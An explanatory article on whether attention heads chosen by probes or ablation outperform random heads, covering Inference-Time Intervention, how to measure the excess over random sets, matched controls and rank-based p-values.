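# Do probe-selected attention heads beat random heads? Measuring the excess and reading a result near zero

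## How probes pick out attention heads

Attention heads are small parallel units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A model with seven billion parameters may have about a thousand of them. Researchers who want to know where a model represents some concept, such as the truth of a statement, often train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each head. They rank the heads by how well their probes do, keep the top few dozen, and describe those heads as specialised for the concept. The ranking alone does not show whether the top heads differ much from heads drawn at random.

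### Where a head sits in the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting representation and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

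Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. For the current token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens up to that point (its attention pattern) and uses them to average vectors it derives from those tokens. The result is a vector much shorter than the residual stream, and a matrix called the output projection maps it back to full width.

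Software usually stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one big matrix, which makes it look as if the heads were blended together. But the matrix splits into one block per head, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the same computation is then a plain sum. Leaving out the MLP and some rescaling steps, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the update at layer *l* as

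$$r^{l+1} = r^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_h^{l}\, o_h^{l}$$

where $r^l$ is the residual stream before the layer, $o_h^l$ is the output of head *h*, and $W_h^l$ is that head's block of the output projection. The 7B model in their experiments has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 heads in all. Each $o_h$ holds 128 numbers and the residual stream holds 4,096.

Because every head has its own term in the sum, a researcher can inspect one term, add something to it or delete it, and leave the other heads in that layer as they were. (Heads in later layers will then receive a different input, so the isolation only goes so far.)

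### The recipe in Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) set out a way of choosing heads that later papers still follow or use as a baseline. They had noticed that LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, often wrote false answers to questions, even though a classifier trained on its internal activations could tell true answers from false ones fairly well. Their method, ITI, uses those activations to change what the model writes.

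Li and colleagues took their data from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions (for example, what happens if you smash a mirror). Each question has 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers on average, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output $o_h$, before the output projection, at the last token, where the head can attend to the whole question and answer.

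They then fitted one linear probe per head. Each probe is a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of the head's 128 numbers into a probability that the answer is true. They fitted the probe on four fifths of the pairs and used its accuracy on the remaining fifth as the head's score. The best head, number 18 in layer 14, scored 83.3%. In every layer, the probes for many heads did about as well as chance. Li and colleagues describe the result as a pattern of specialisation.

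Two details of the set-up make the scores look slightly better than they are. The paper treats 50% as the accuracy of guessing, but false answers outnumber true ones in the benchmark, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The paper also describes splitting the data for this experiment by question-answer pair, so different answers to the same question can appear in both the training and validation sets. This may make the validation set easier than a set of new questions. Both details matter for a head that scores 60%, but they don't come close to explaining a score of 83.3%.

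Li and colleagues ranked all 1,024 heads by score and kept the top *k*. They chose 48, a little under 5% of the total, after trying various values on a tenth of the questions. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical argument for the number.

The last step is the intervention. For each of the 48 heads they computed the average output over true answers and the average over false answers, and took the direction that leads from the false average to the true one. While the model generates text, ITI shifts the head's output along that direction at every token:

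$$o_h \;\rightarrow\; o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength (15 in their chosen setting). The other 976 heads receive no shift. Because the shift is constant, it is equivalent to one fixed vector per layer, which can be added to the model's bias terms.

For the main tests of generated answers, the team chose heads and directions using half of the questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. In each round, the test questions were not used to choose the heads.

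On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the abstract reports a rise in truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. That figure is the product of a score for true answers and a score for informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to every question. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. Multiple-choice accuracy, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%.

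These are small models from early 2023 and the numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use. IBM's documentation page for a steering toolkit, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, lists 48 heads and a strength of 15 as the paper's defaults. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, applied much the same selection to a small reasoning model. They labelled each step of its written reasoning as linear or non-linear by looking for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then fitted a linear probe on every head at the end of each step. They used the name "cognitive heads" for those whose probes had high accuracy, which was above 85% in some regions of the model.

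A name like that depends on the assumption that heads with more accurate probes hold more of the desired knowledge. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), a follow-up to ITI, states this assumption explicitly.

### What Li and colleagues compared the selected heads with

The ITI paper includes controls. The table gives its results for LLaMA-7B, with each variant at its best-performing strength. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions.

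| Intervention (Li and colleagues) | True × informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Random directions | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| Direction of the probe's weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| All heads | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates from any head | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |
| Top heads, difference of means | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

Shifts in random directions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the direction matters. This result is not evidence about the choice of heads, and the paper does not state which heads received the random shifts.

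Shifting the top-ranked heads beat shifting every head, and Li and colleagues conclude that a sparse intervention works better. But this comparison changes how many heads are shifted as well as which ones. The best strength also differed, at 5 for all heads and 20 for the selected ones, presumably because shifting a thousand heads at once disrupts the model at a lower strength.

For the single-coordinate row, Li and colleagues trained one probe on all the heads together and shifted the coordinates with the largest weights, using as many coordinates as the selected heads contain. Truthfulness was higher than with whole heads, but the answers were much less informative and the model was disturbed much more. The advantage of picking whole heads therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

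The table has no row for a random set of heads of the same size, a comparison that Wang and Veitch later ran. Zhang and colleagues did compare steering the top 7% of heads by probe accuracy with steering the bottom 7%. Steering the top heads clearly changed the number of reasoning steps, while steering the bottom heads hardly changed it. But a gap between the best and worst heads is a much weaker finding than a gap between the best heads and ordinary ones.

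### Other ways to rank heads

Probe accuracy is one of several ways to select heads, and some work ranks them by attention pattern instead. *ATTNPO* (2026) scores each head by how often it attends more to an essential step of reasoning than to a redundant one. Most heads scored at or below the 50% expected by chance, and a small number scored above 90%. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of language models, uses an "induction score" to find heads that attend back to earlier repeats of the current text. The article notes that this score only matches exact tokens, so it misses heads that do a looser version of the same thing.

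Other methods select heads by their effect on the output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head adds directly to the predicted token's score and ignores what later layers do with the head's output. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heads whose output can best be rebuilt from the directions the model uses to produce a short list of concept words. These methods and probes measure different properties of a head, so there is no reason to expect them to select the same heads.

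### Decoding, steering and removal

Three things can be measured about a set of heads, however it was chosen, and papers on specialised heads tend to conflate them.

The probe measures decoding, meaning how well an outside classifier can recover the label from $o_h$. The score doesn't depend on the output projection or any later layer, so replacing everything downstream of the head with noise would not change it.

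Steering means changing a head's output or attention while the model runs, to shift the model's behaviour in a chosen way. The effect depends on the head and on the direction and strength of the change. ITI's results show that a direction used for decoding can be less effective for steering. The probe separates true answers from false ones along the direction of its weights, but shifting heads along that direction raised the combined score only to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of means. Li and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

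ITI's results also vary between models. Tallini and colleagues ran it as a baseline for making models less toxic, and it cut the toxicity score of Mistral-7B from 0.237 to 0.102 but raised that of deepseek-7b from 0.241 to 0.332. The heads, the direction or the strength could be responsible for a failure like this, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Removal, or ablation, takes away what a head normally contributes, for example by setting $o_h$ to zero, and measures what changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses ablation to select heads. It zeroes each head in turn on 300 fact-checking examples, records how much the model's uncertainty changes in either direction, and keeps the 100 heads with the largest average change. Ablation can provide evidence of whether the model normally relies on a head. Steering cannot show that, because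 it adds something that was not there before. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) studies factual knowledge in MLP layers, but it makes a related point that also applies to heads: a successful edit to a component does not show that editing it was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit.

Li and colleagues claim that a subset of heads plays an outsized role in processing truth. They ranked heads by how well probes could decode truth from them, and showed that shifting the activations of the selected heads steered the model. They did not test what the model does without those heads.

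Even the decoding result is hard to interpret without more numbers. When Li and colleagues trained a single probe on all heads together, it reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best head. The heads may largely carry the same information, or a probe with 131,072 inputs and fewer than 5,000 training examples may have been unable to use the additional information in the other heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) found a signal spread across many heads. It probed all 960 heads of a model for information about whether answers were correct, and it took 526 of them to account for 80% of the total predictive signal. That figure does not apply to truthfulness in LLaMA, because those probes were small neural networks and the concept was different.

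A selected head's score means little without the scores of other heads for comparison. A probe accuracy of 83% stands out if the typical head in the model scores 58%, but hardly does if the typical head scores 80%. The ITI paper prints the accuracy of its best head but shows the others as shades of blue on a heat map, so a reader can only estimate what 48 of those others, chosen at random, would have scored.

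## Defining the excess over random heads

The comparison missing from the ITI paper is a subtraction. A researcher scores the selected heads, scores many random sets of the same size in the same way, and takes the difference:

$$E = S(A) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} S(R_b)$$

Here $E$ is the selection excess, $A$ is the set of *k* selected heads, $R_1$ to $R_B$ are random sets of *k* heads each, and $S$ is the score, signed so that a larger number means a stronger effect. The score has to come from held-out data, which the researcher used neither to train the probes nor to choose the heads, because choosing heads inflates their scores on the data used to choose them.

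The formula averages over many random sets because a single set can be badly unrepresentative. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ablated random heads in Pythia 1B, a small open model that gets 4% of answers right on a synthetic copying test. Ablating the first random set raised accuracy to 36%. Across eight more sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%.

### A toy case with eight heads

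Suppose a model has eight heads, and the probes on them have held-out accuracies of 0.78, 0.76, 0.75, 0.74, 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.70. A researcher had already selected two of these heads using other data, the ones now at 0.78 and 0.75. The head at 0.76 must have ranked a little lower on the earlier data, which easily happens when heads are this close. We score a set of heads by their average accuracy, so the selected pair scores 0.765.

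The other six heads average 0.732, which gives an excess of 0.033. If the random pairs can include the selected heads, the baseline is the average of all eight heads, 0.740, and the excess falls by a quarter to 0.025, even though the model is the same.

The size of the loss is easy to derive. Call the average score of the *k* selected heads $a$, and the average score of the other $M-k$ heads $b$. Random sets drawn from all $M$ heads score, on average, the mean over all of them. Subtracting that mean from $a$ gives

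$$E_{\text{all}} = a - \left[\frac{k}{M}\,a + \left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right) b\right] = \left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)(a-b)$$

and $a-b$ is the excess over the unselected heads. In the toy case the factor is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.025.

The factor is 0.984 for 16 heads out of 1,024, a negligible reduction, and 0.953 for the 48 heads of ITI. But if a study selects 38% of all heads, the factor is 0.62, and a true gap of 5 points is measured as 3.1. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ablates up to half of a model's heads and avoids this problem by keeping the random sets separate from the selected ones. However, its random sets have to avoid two selections at once. If those selections don't overlap and each takes more than a third of the model, too few heads remain for a random set of the same size.

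Even when the factor is close to 1, leaving the selected heads out of the random pool can change the baseline a lot. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on a copying task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. The score was the fall in the log-probability of the right word, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples averaged 0.412 nats on the other half. A thousand random sets of five, drawn from all 144 heads, averaged 0.029, so the excess is 0.383. Leaving the selected heads out of the pool would raise the excess only to 0.397, but it would lower the random average from 0.029 to about 0.015. About half of the original random average therefore comes from the five selected heads.

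### Standard deviations and ratios

An excess of 0.033 is hard to judge without some sense of scale. One option is to divide it by the standard deviation of the score across random sets. Another is to give the average random score as a share of the selected score. Here are both for the toy case, counting every possible pair of heads as equally likely:

| | Random pairs from the other six | Random pairs from all eight |
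|---|---|---|
| Average random score | 0.732 | 0.740 |
| Excess | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation across pairs | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Excess ÷ standard deviation | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Random ÷ selected | 96% | 97% |

A mixed pool shrinks the standardised excess more than the plain excess, because including the selected heads both narrows the gap and widens the spread.

The standardised form also hides the size of the effect and depends on the number of heads in the set. For averaged scores, the standard deviation across random sets is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where σ is the standard deviation across single heads and k is the number of heads in each set. If σ is 0.04, a gap of 0.03 is 1.5 standard deviations for a set of 4 heads and more than 5 for a set of 48. The selected heads are no better in the larger set, but the standardised gap grows because averages over more random heads vary less.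 Since random scores needn't follow a bell curve, many papers instead report the selected set's rank among the random sets.

The ratio depends on where zero is set. A figure of 96% makes the benefit of selection look too small, because a probe that guesses would already score 0.50 if the two labels are equally common. Relative to that baseline, the random pairs score 0.232 and the selected pair 0.265, which gives a ratio of 87%. Ablation effects have a natural zero, but the ratio becomes unstable when ablating random heads has almost no effect.

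The results in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) show how far the three forms can diverge. The study ablated heads chosen by their attention patterns in models of about a billion parameters, and compared each set with ten random sets from the same layers. One task was to pick the right name from a sentence that mentions two people, and the other was to continue a sequence. The table shows the drops in accuracy in percentage points.

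| Model and task | Selected | Random, mean (SD) | Excess | Excess ÷ SD | Random ÷ selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, names | about 17 | 0.5 (5.1) | about 16.5 | 3.2 | 3% |
| Pythia, sequences | 38 | 21.0 (29.5) | 17 | 0.6 | 55% |
| OLMo, sequences | 80.5 | 57.5 (18.1) | 23 | 1.3 | 71% |

The excess is about the same for OLMoE and Pythia, but in Pythia it is well within the spread of the random sets, whose effects ranged from a 73-point fall to a 1-point rise. For OLMoE the paper gives the inverse ratio, 34×, and the 17 in the table is calculated from it. Such a ratio is unreliable because, with ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the random mean of 0.5 is uncertain by about 1.6 points. The true ratio could be 10 or undefined, while the gap of 16 or 17 points would hardly change.

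OLMo has the largest excess of the three but the least impressive ratio. Removing almost any heads from those layers badly damages task performance, and removing the selected ones damages it somewhat more. Giving only the 23 points or only the 71% would be misleading. Reporting the selected and random scores alongside the spread lets readers calculate either figure.

### Each kind of score has its own excess

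The claim that these heads beat random heads is incomplete without the score used to compare them. Decoding, steering and ablation each give a separate excess, and the same heads can have a large excess on one measure and none on another.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. They chose heads by how strongly they attend to the part of an image that a question is about, rather than with a probe, but the measurement works the same way. They forced the attention of one set of 100 heads towards either the picture with the right answer or a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. The selected heads scored 0.148 and random heads from the same layers averaged 0.147, so the steering excess is 0.001.

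Then they blocked the same 100 heads from attending to the image at all, which is a partial ablation. The score was the drop in the probability of the right answer minus the drop on an unrelated image. It was 0.126 for the selected heads and averaged −0.001 for 250 random sets, an excess of 0.127, or 19 standard deviations. The number of standard deviations is large partly because random sets vary so little on this measure, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. For steering, Kadir and Sonntag's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the same excess would have been only half a standard deviation.

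The excess over random heads can also differ between ablation and decoding. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected heads in three models by how much ablating them damaged performance on one family of prompts, such as arithmetic or dates. The damage was extreme compared with that from ablating random sets. But the activations of random heads from the same layers separated the families of prompts at least as well as those of the selected heads, so the decoding excess was zero or negative. Probe-based selection looks for a positive decoding excess, which is weak evidence that the heads affect behaviour.

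The word "ablation" does not fully specify a score. While checking some existing code, Huang found that it zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output *after* the output projection, when the contributions of all twelve heads were already mixed, so it removed no particular head. Its per-head effects had almost no correlation (0.06) with those of the correct method, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. The score also depends on the unit of measurement. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of the copying examples right, so for many heads, ablation could lower the probability of the correct answer without changing any of the model's answers. The excess in accuracy could therefore be close to zero even when the excess in log-probability is not.

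### Averages of single heads and effects of whole sets

Huang computed the ablation score of a set as in the toy case, by averaging over its heads. The score of 0.412 is therefore the mean effect of removing one of the five heads while the other four stay in place. This method takes little compute, because after 144 single ablations the thousand random sets can be scored without running the model again. The mean describes the typical selected head. To find out whether the model needs the set, a researcher has to remove all its heads together.

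Removing heads one at a time can give a very different result from removing them together. Xu trained a model of 51 million parameters to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text, and identified four heads in its first layer that seemed to do the retrieval. The model's accuracy was 0.843. Removing the heads one at a time brought it to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, an average fall of 0.09. Removing all four brought it to 0.151, a fall of 0.69, which is nearly twice the sum of the four separate falls. Removing a control set of four heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847. Xu attributes the pattern to redundancy, because the other heads largely make up for a single missing one. Averaging the single-head effects would therefore have shown only a modest excess.

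Removing heads together can also do less damage than the sum of their individual effects. For the five heads that Quirke selected in a Llama model for questions about digits, the damage from removing each head separately added up to 0.63 nats, while removing all five together did 0.55 nats of damage.

Decoding has the same ambiguity. A researcher can average the accuracies of the separate probes, combine the probes' predictions and score the combination, or train one new probe on all the selected heads. *HalluTracer* (2026), a method for predicting whether a model's answer will be true, tests the choice of heads by averaging the chosen heads' probabilities within each layer and then across layers. (The finished detector uses the probes' logits, their scores before conversion to probabilities.) The random baseline in this test takes one head per layer and repeats the draw 50 times. *HalluTracer*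 argues that if the heads are largely redundant, random choices should do about as well as ranked ones. Combining predictions can raise accuracy more for a random set than for a selected one, since weaker probes have more room to improve. The excess would then be smaller than the gap between the average accuracies of the separate probes.

The factor 1 − k/M holds only for averaged scores. With a joint score, the effect of letting selected heads into the random sets depends on how the heads interact. In Xu's model, a random set that included one of the four heads would usually leave accuracy close to the baseline, but a set that included three of them might not. No general correction exists, so keeping the selected heads out of the random sets is safer.

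### What papers call it

The selected-minus-random quantity seems to have no established name, and "selection excess" is just a description. Xu calls it both a "matched-random differential" and a "specificity differential", terms that both appear in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares a selected set with 200 control sets of similar heads from the same layers, acting on each set as a whole, and calls the outcome "specificity". In one test the selected heads had an effect of 1.092, while the control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. Huang and Kadir and Sonntag report the comparison without naming it.

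"Specificity" is a confusing term here because it and "selectivity" already have other meanings in the same literature. Both often refer to how the effects of the same heads differ between two tasks. They can also refer to how well a probe does on real labels compared with random ones. Xu uses "selectivity" for a head's attention to certain positions, divided by what those positions would get if attention were spread evenly. Readers therefore need to check which quantities a paper compares when it uses either word.

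### Target task minus control task

Suppose that ablating a set of heads damages a model's copying. The heads may do something that only copying needs, or they may do something that everything needs. To tell these apart, researchers measure the damage on a control task as well and subtract it:

$$T(A) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(A) - \Delta_{\text{control}}(A)$$

This is task specificity. It doesn't involve a comparison with random heads, and it can be large for both selected and random heads. Some papers express it as a ratio. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies how models flatter their users, reports a separate specificity ratio for each of three forms of flattery. In one layer, the head with the largest overall effect had a ratio of about 0.3, which indicates that its role is general.

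Quirke tests several control tasks and subtracts the largest damage found on any of them. Under this strict standard, a head with no special role will tend to score below zero, because the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be high. The level to expect from random heads can therefore only be found by scoring random heads.

The excess can be computed for task specificity as for any other score, and rearranging the terms gives a difference of differences:

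$$E_T = T(A) - \overline{T(R)} = E_{\text{target}} - E_{\text{control}}$$

where the bar is the average over random sets. Huang used addition problems as the control task, in GPT-2 small and in the smaller DistilGPT2. The middle row of this table follows from the other two.

| Excess over random heads (nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| On copying | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| On arithmetic | 0.255 | 0.037 |
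| In task specificity | 0.128 | 0.469 |

In GPT-2 small, two thirds of the excess on copying also appears on arithmetic. The selected heads clearly matter more than random heads, but much of their importance is not specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, nearly all of the excess is specific to copying.

A difference of differences is also noisier than a single difference. In GPT-2 small, the middle 90% of random sets spanned 0.146 nats for the copying effect and 0.293 for task specificity. About 8% of random sets did as well as the selected heads on specificity, and that rose to 27% when Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200. Besides, the subtraction treats a nat on one task as equal to a nat on the other. GPT-2 small never gets the arithmetic right, so it isn't clear what losing a quarter of a nat there means.

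### Real labels minus random labels

The remaining meaning of "selectivity" comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn a task by itself, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because they made the labels up at random, the model's activations can't contain them, and a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

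They tested it on parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real labels, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5.

The check still catches false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes to find the colour of an object in the activations of six models. The probes scored 82% to 88% on a lenient measure that accepts the right answer anywhere in the top ten, but control probes scored higher in all six models. With only about eight colours in the data, a probe could do well by learning which labels were common.

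*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word one fixed label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the tasks look nothing like real language and rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks would make its own probe the least selective of those it compared, the opposite of what its other tests had suggested.

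For a concept like truthfulness, the random labels need some structure that a probe could exploit. If every statement gets its own random label, a probe learns nothing that applies to new statements and will score at chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives one random label to all the states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to rule out position as a shortcut. In the ITI data, answers to the same question can fall on both sides of the split, so giving each question one random label would show how much a probe gains by recognising the question.

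Selectivity and the selection excess measure different things. If every head in a model had a selectivity of 26 points, the selected heads would be no more selective than the rest. The excess removes part of the problem that worried Hewitt and Liang, because the probes on selected and random heads have the same form and the same training data, so most of what the probes could learn by themselves cancels out, though some may remain. In ELMo, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer. Heads may differ in the same way. As with task specificity, the excess in selectivity is the excess on real labels minus the excess on random ones. If selected heads beat random heads by 5 points on both, they make the shortcut easier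 to learn, and the result is no evidence that they hold more of the concept.

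## Choosing which random heads to compare with

The size of the excess depends on which heads the random sets can include. A researcher can draw random heads from the whole model, from the layers that contain the selected heads, or only from heads in those layers that resemble the selected ones on some measured property. Each restriction makes the comparison stricter and rules out another explanation for a high score.

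### From any head to closely matched heads

Comparing with random heads from anywhere in the model shows whether any *k* heads would have done as well. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model attends to the sentences of its own written reasoning. It found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The 16 strongest receiver heads mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. The average for randomly selected heads was 0.45, so most of the overlap is common to heads in general and isn't evidence that receiver heads share a role.

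Bogdan and colleagues also report that ablating receiver heads lowers accuracy more than ablating random heads. Receiver heads are more common in later layers, so random heads drawn from the whole model would on average come from earlier layers. Heads at different depths have different functions, so comparing receiver heads with these random heads could not separate the effect of the attention pattern from the effect of depth.

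A layer-matched control accounts for depth by drawing as many random heads from each layer as there are selected heads in that layer. Kadir and Sonntag used all three kinds of pool in their study of a vision-language model. For the layer-matched control, they drew each random head uniformly from the same layer as the selected head it replaced, excluding the selected heads and never drawing the same head twice within a set.

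Suppose a selection has three heads in layer 12 and two in layer 20 of a model with 32 heads per layer. Each random set then takes three of the 29 remaining heads in layer 12 and two of the 30 remaining in layer 20, which allows about 1.6 million different sets. Different sets can share heads, but repeating a head within a set would reduce the number of distinct heads ablated, and ablating a head twice has the same effect as ablating it once. If a researcher drew 100 heads from a pool of a thousand and allowed repeats, about five of the draws would repeat a head already drawn.

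Heads in the same layer still differ in how much they attend to the relevant tokens and in how large a vector they add to the residual stream. Removing a head with a large output may hurt performance more, regardless of what the head encodes, so the strictest controls match on such features too. Kadir and Sonntag sorted heads into five bands by the share of their attention that goes to image tokens, measured on 200 unrelated images. They drew each random head from the same layer and band as the selected head, or from the nearest band in that layer when no heads were left.

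*Copying Before Suppression* matches control heads to the selected heads on six features at once. It studies an early training checkpoint of Pythia 160M on sentences that mention one name once and another twice. The correct next word is the name mentioned once. The model rarely ranks either name first, but it usually gives the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one. The selected heads contribute to this preference by copying the repeated name. Three features are the head's attention to each of the three name mentions. The others are the size of its output, how strongly that output directly raises the score of the repeated name, and how much the information it reads at the first mention depends on which name is there. The study ranks the other heads in each layer by their distance from the selected head on these features, and builds 200 control sets.

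| Random heads come from | A high excess rules out | It could still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer | That any *k* heads would do as well | The depth of the selected heads |
| The same layers, in the same numbers | Depth alone | General traits such as output size |
| The same layers, with similar features | The matched features, if the match is close | Features nobody measured |

### The rank p-value and its floor

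The rank of the selected set among the random sets gives a p-value:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Here *R* is the number of random sets and *b* is the number of them that score at least as high as the selected set. If the selected heads were just another random draw, their set would be equally likely to land at any rank among the *R* + 1 sets, and the formula gives its chance of ranking at least as high as it did. The 1 in the numerator counts the selected set itself, so p cannot be zero.

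With 20 random sets, p cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048, however far the selected set is above the rest. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, which is enough if a study tests a single selection. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 selections. If the 12 tests were independent and no selection were better than random, the chance that at least one would beat all 20 of its random sets would be 44%.

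They used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. A selection that beats all its random sets then gets the following values:

| Random sets | Lowest possible p | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

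A corrected p-value below 0.05 requires at least 240 random draws, so Kadir and Sonntag reran two of their settings with 250. Even then, a single random set scoring at or above the selected set would have doubled the corrected p-value to 0.096. None of the 250 random sets in either setting came close to the selected set's score.

A selection can have a low p-value even when its effect is small. In a rerun on new images with 100 random sets per setting, two selections beat every random set on the masking test with scores of only 0.004 and 0.001, when the highest attainable score was 0.716. They could do so because masking random heads hardly changed the score.

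In another test, Kadir and Sonntag compared one selected set of 20 heads with one random set on 880 questions. The random set reached 73% of the selected set's steering score (0.102 against 0.139), and the p-value for the difference was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The questions are the sample in that calculation, so it shows that these two sets would probably differ on new questions too. It can't show that the selected heads beat random heads in general, however many questions are added, because only one random set was tested.

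### Twelve selections in one model

Kadir and Sonntag used Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They showed it strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to that picture. The 12 settings come from varying three details. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). The pictures were comic panels or photos. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.

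These details greatly changed which heads were selected. Selections from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When only the pictures changed, a median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100. That number was 55 when the question changed and 49 when the tokens that supplied the attention changed.

Each set of 100 heads then went through the two tests described earlier, steering and masking (blocking the heads' attention to the image). The p-values come from 20 layer-matched random sets, or from 250 where the table gives p = 0.004. The average masking score of the random sets is within about 0.004 of zero in every setting.

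| Pictures, question, source of attention | Steering, selected | Steering, random mean | p | Masking, selected | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, position, last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | 1.00 |
| Comics, position, answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.24 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Comics, position, question | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.33 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Comics, object, last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
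| Comics, object, answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Comics, object, question | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.004 |
| Photos, position, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.86 |
| Photos, position, answer | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Photos, position, question | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Photos, object, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 | −0.002 | 0.76 |
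| Photos, object, answer | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| Photos, object, question | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.004 |

No selection steers better than its random sets at any conventional significance threshold. Layer-matched random sets score from −0.34 to +0.84, and sets drawn from any layer score from −0.36 to +0.77, so layer matching does little to reduce the spread. Within a single setting, the scores of 20 random sets with the same per-layer head counts can differ by as much as 1.1. The amount of attention those heads normally give to images explains about 3% of the variation.

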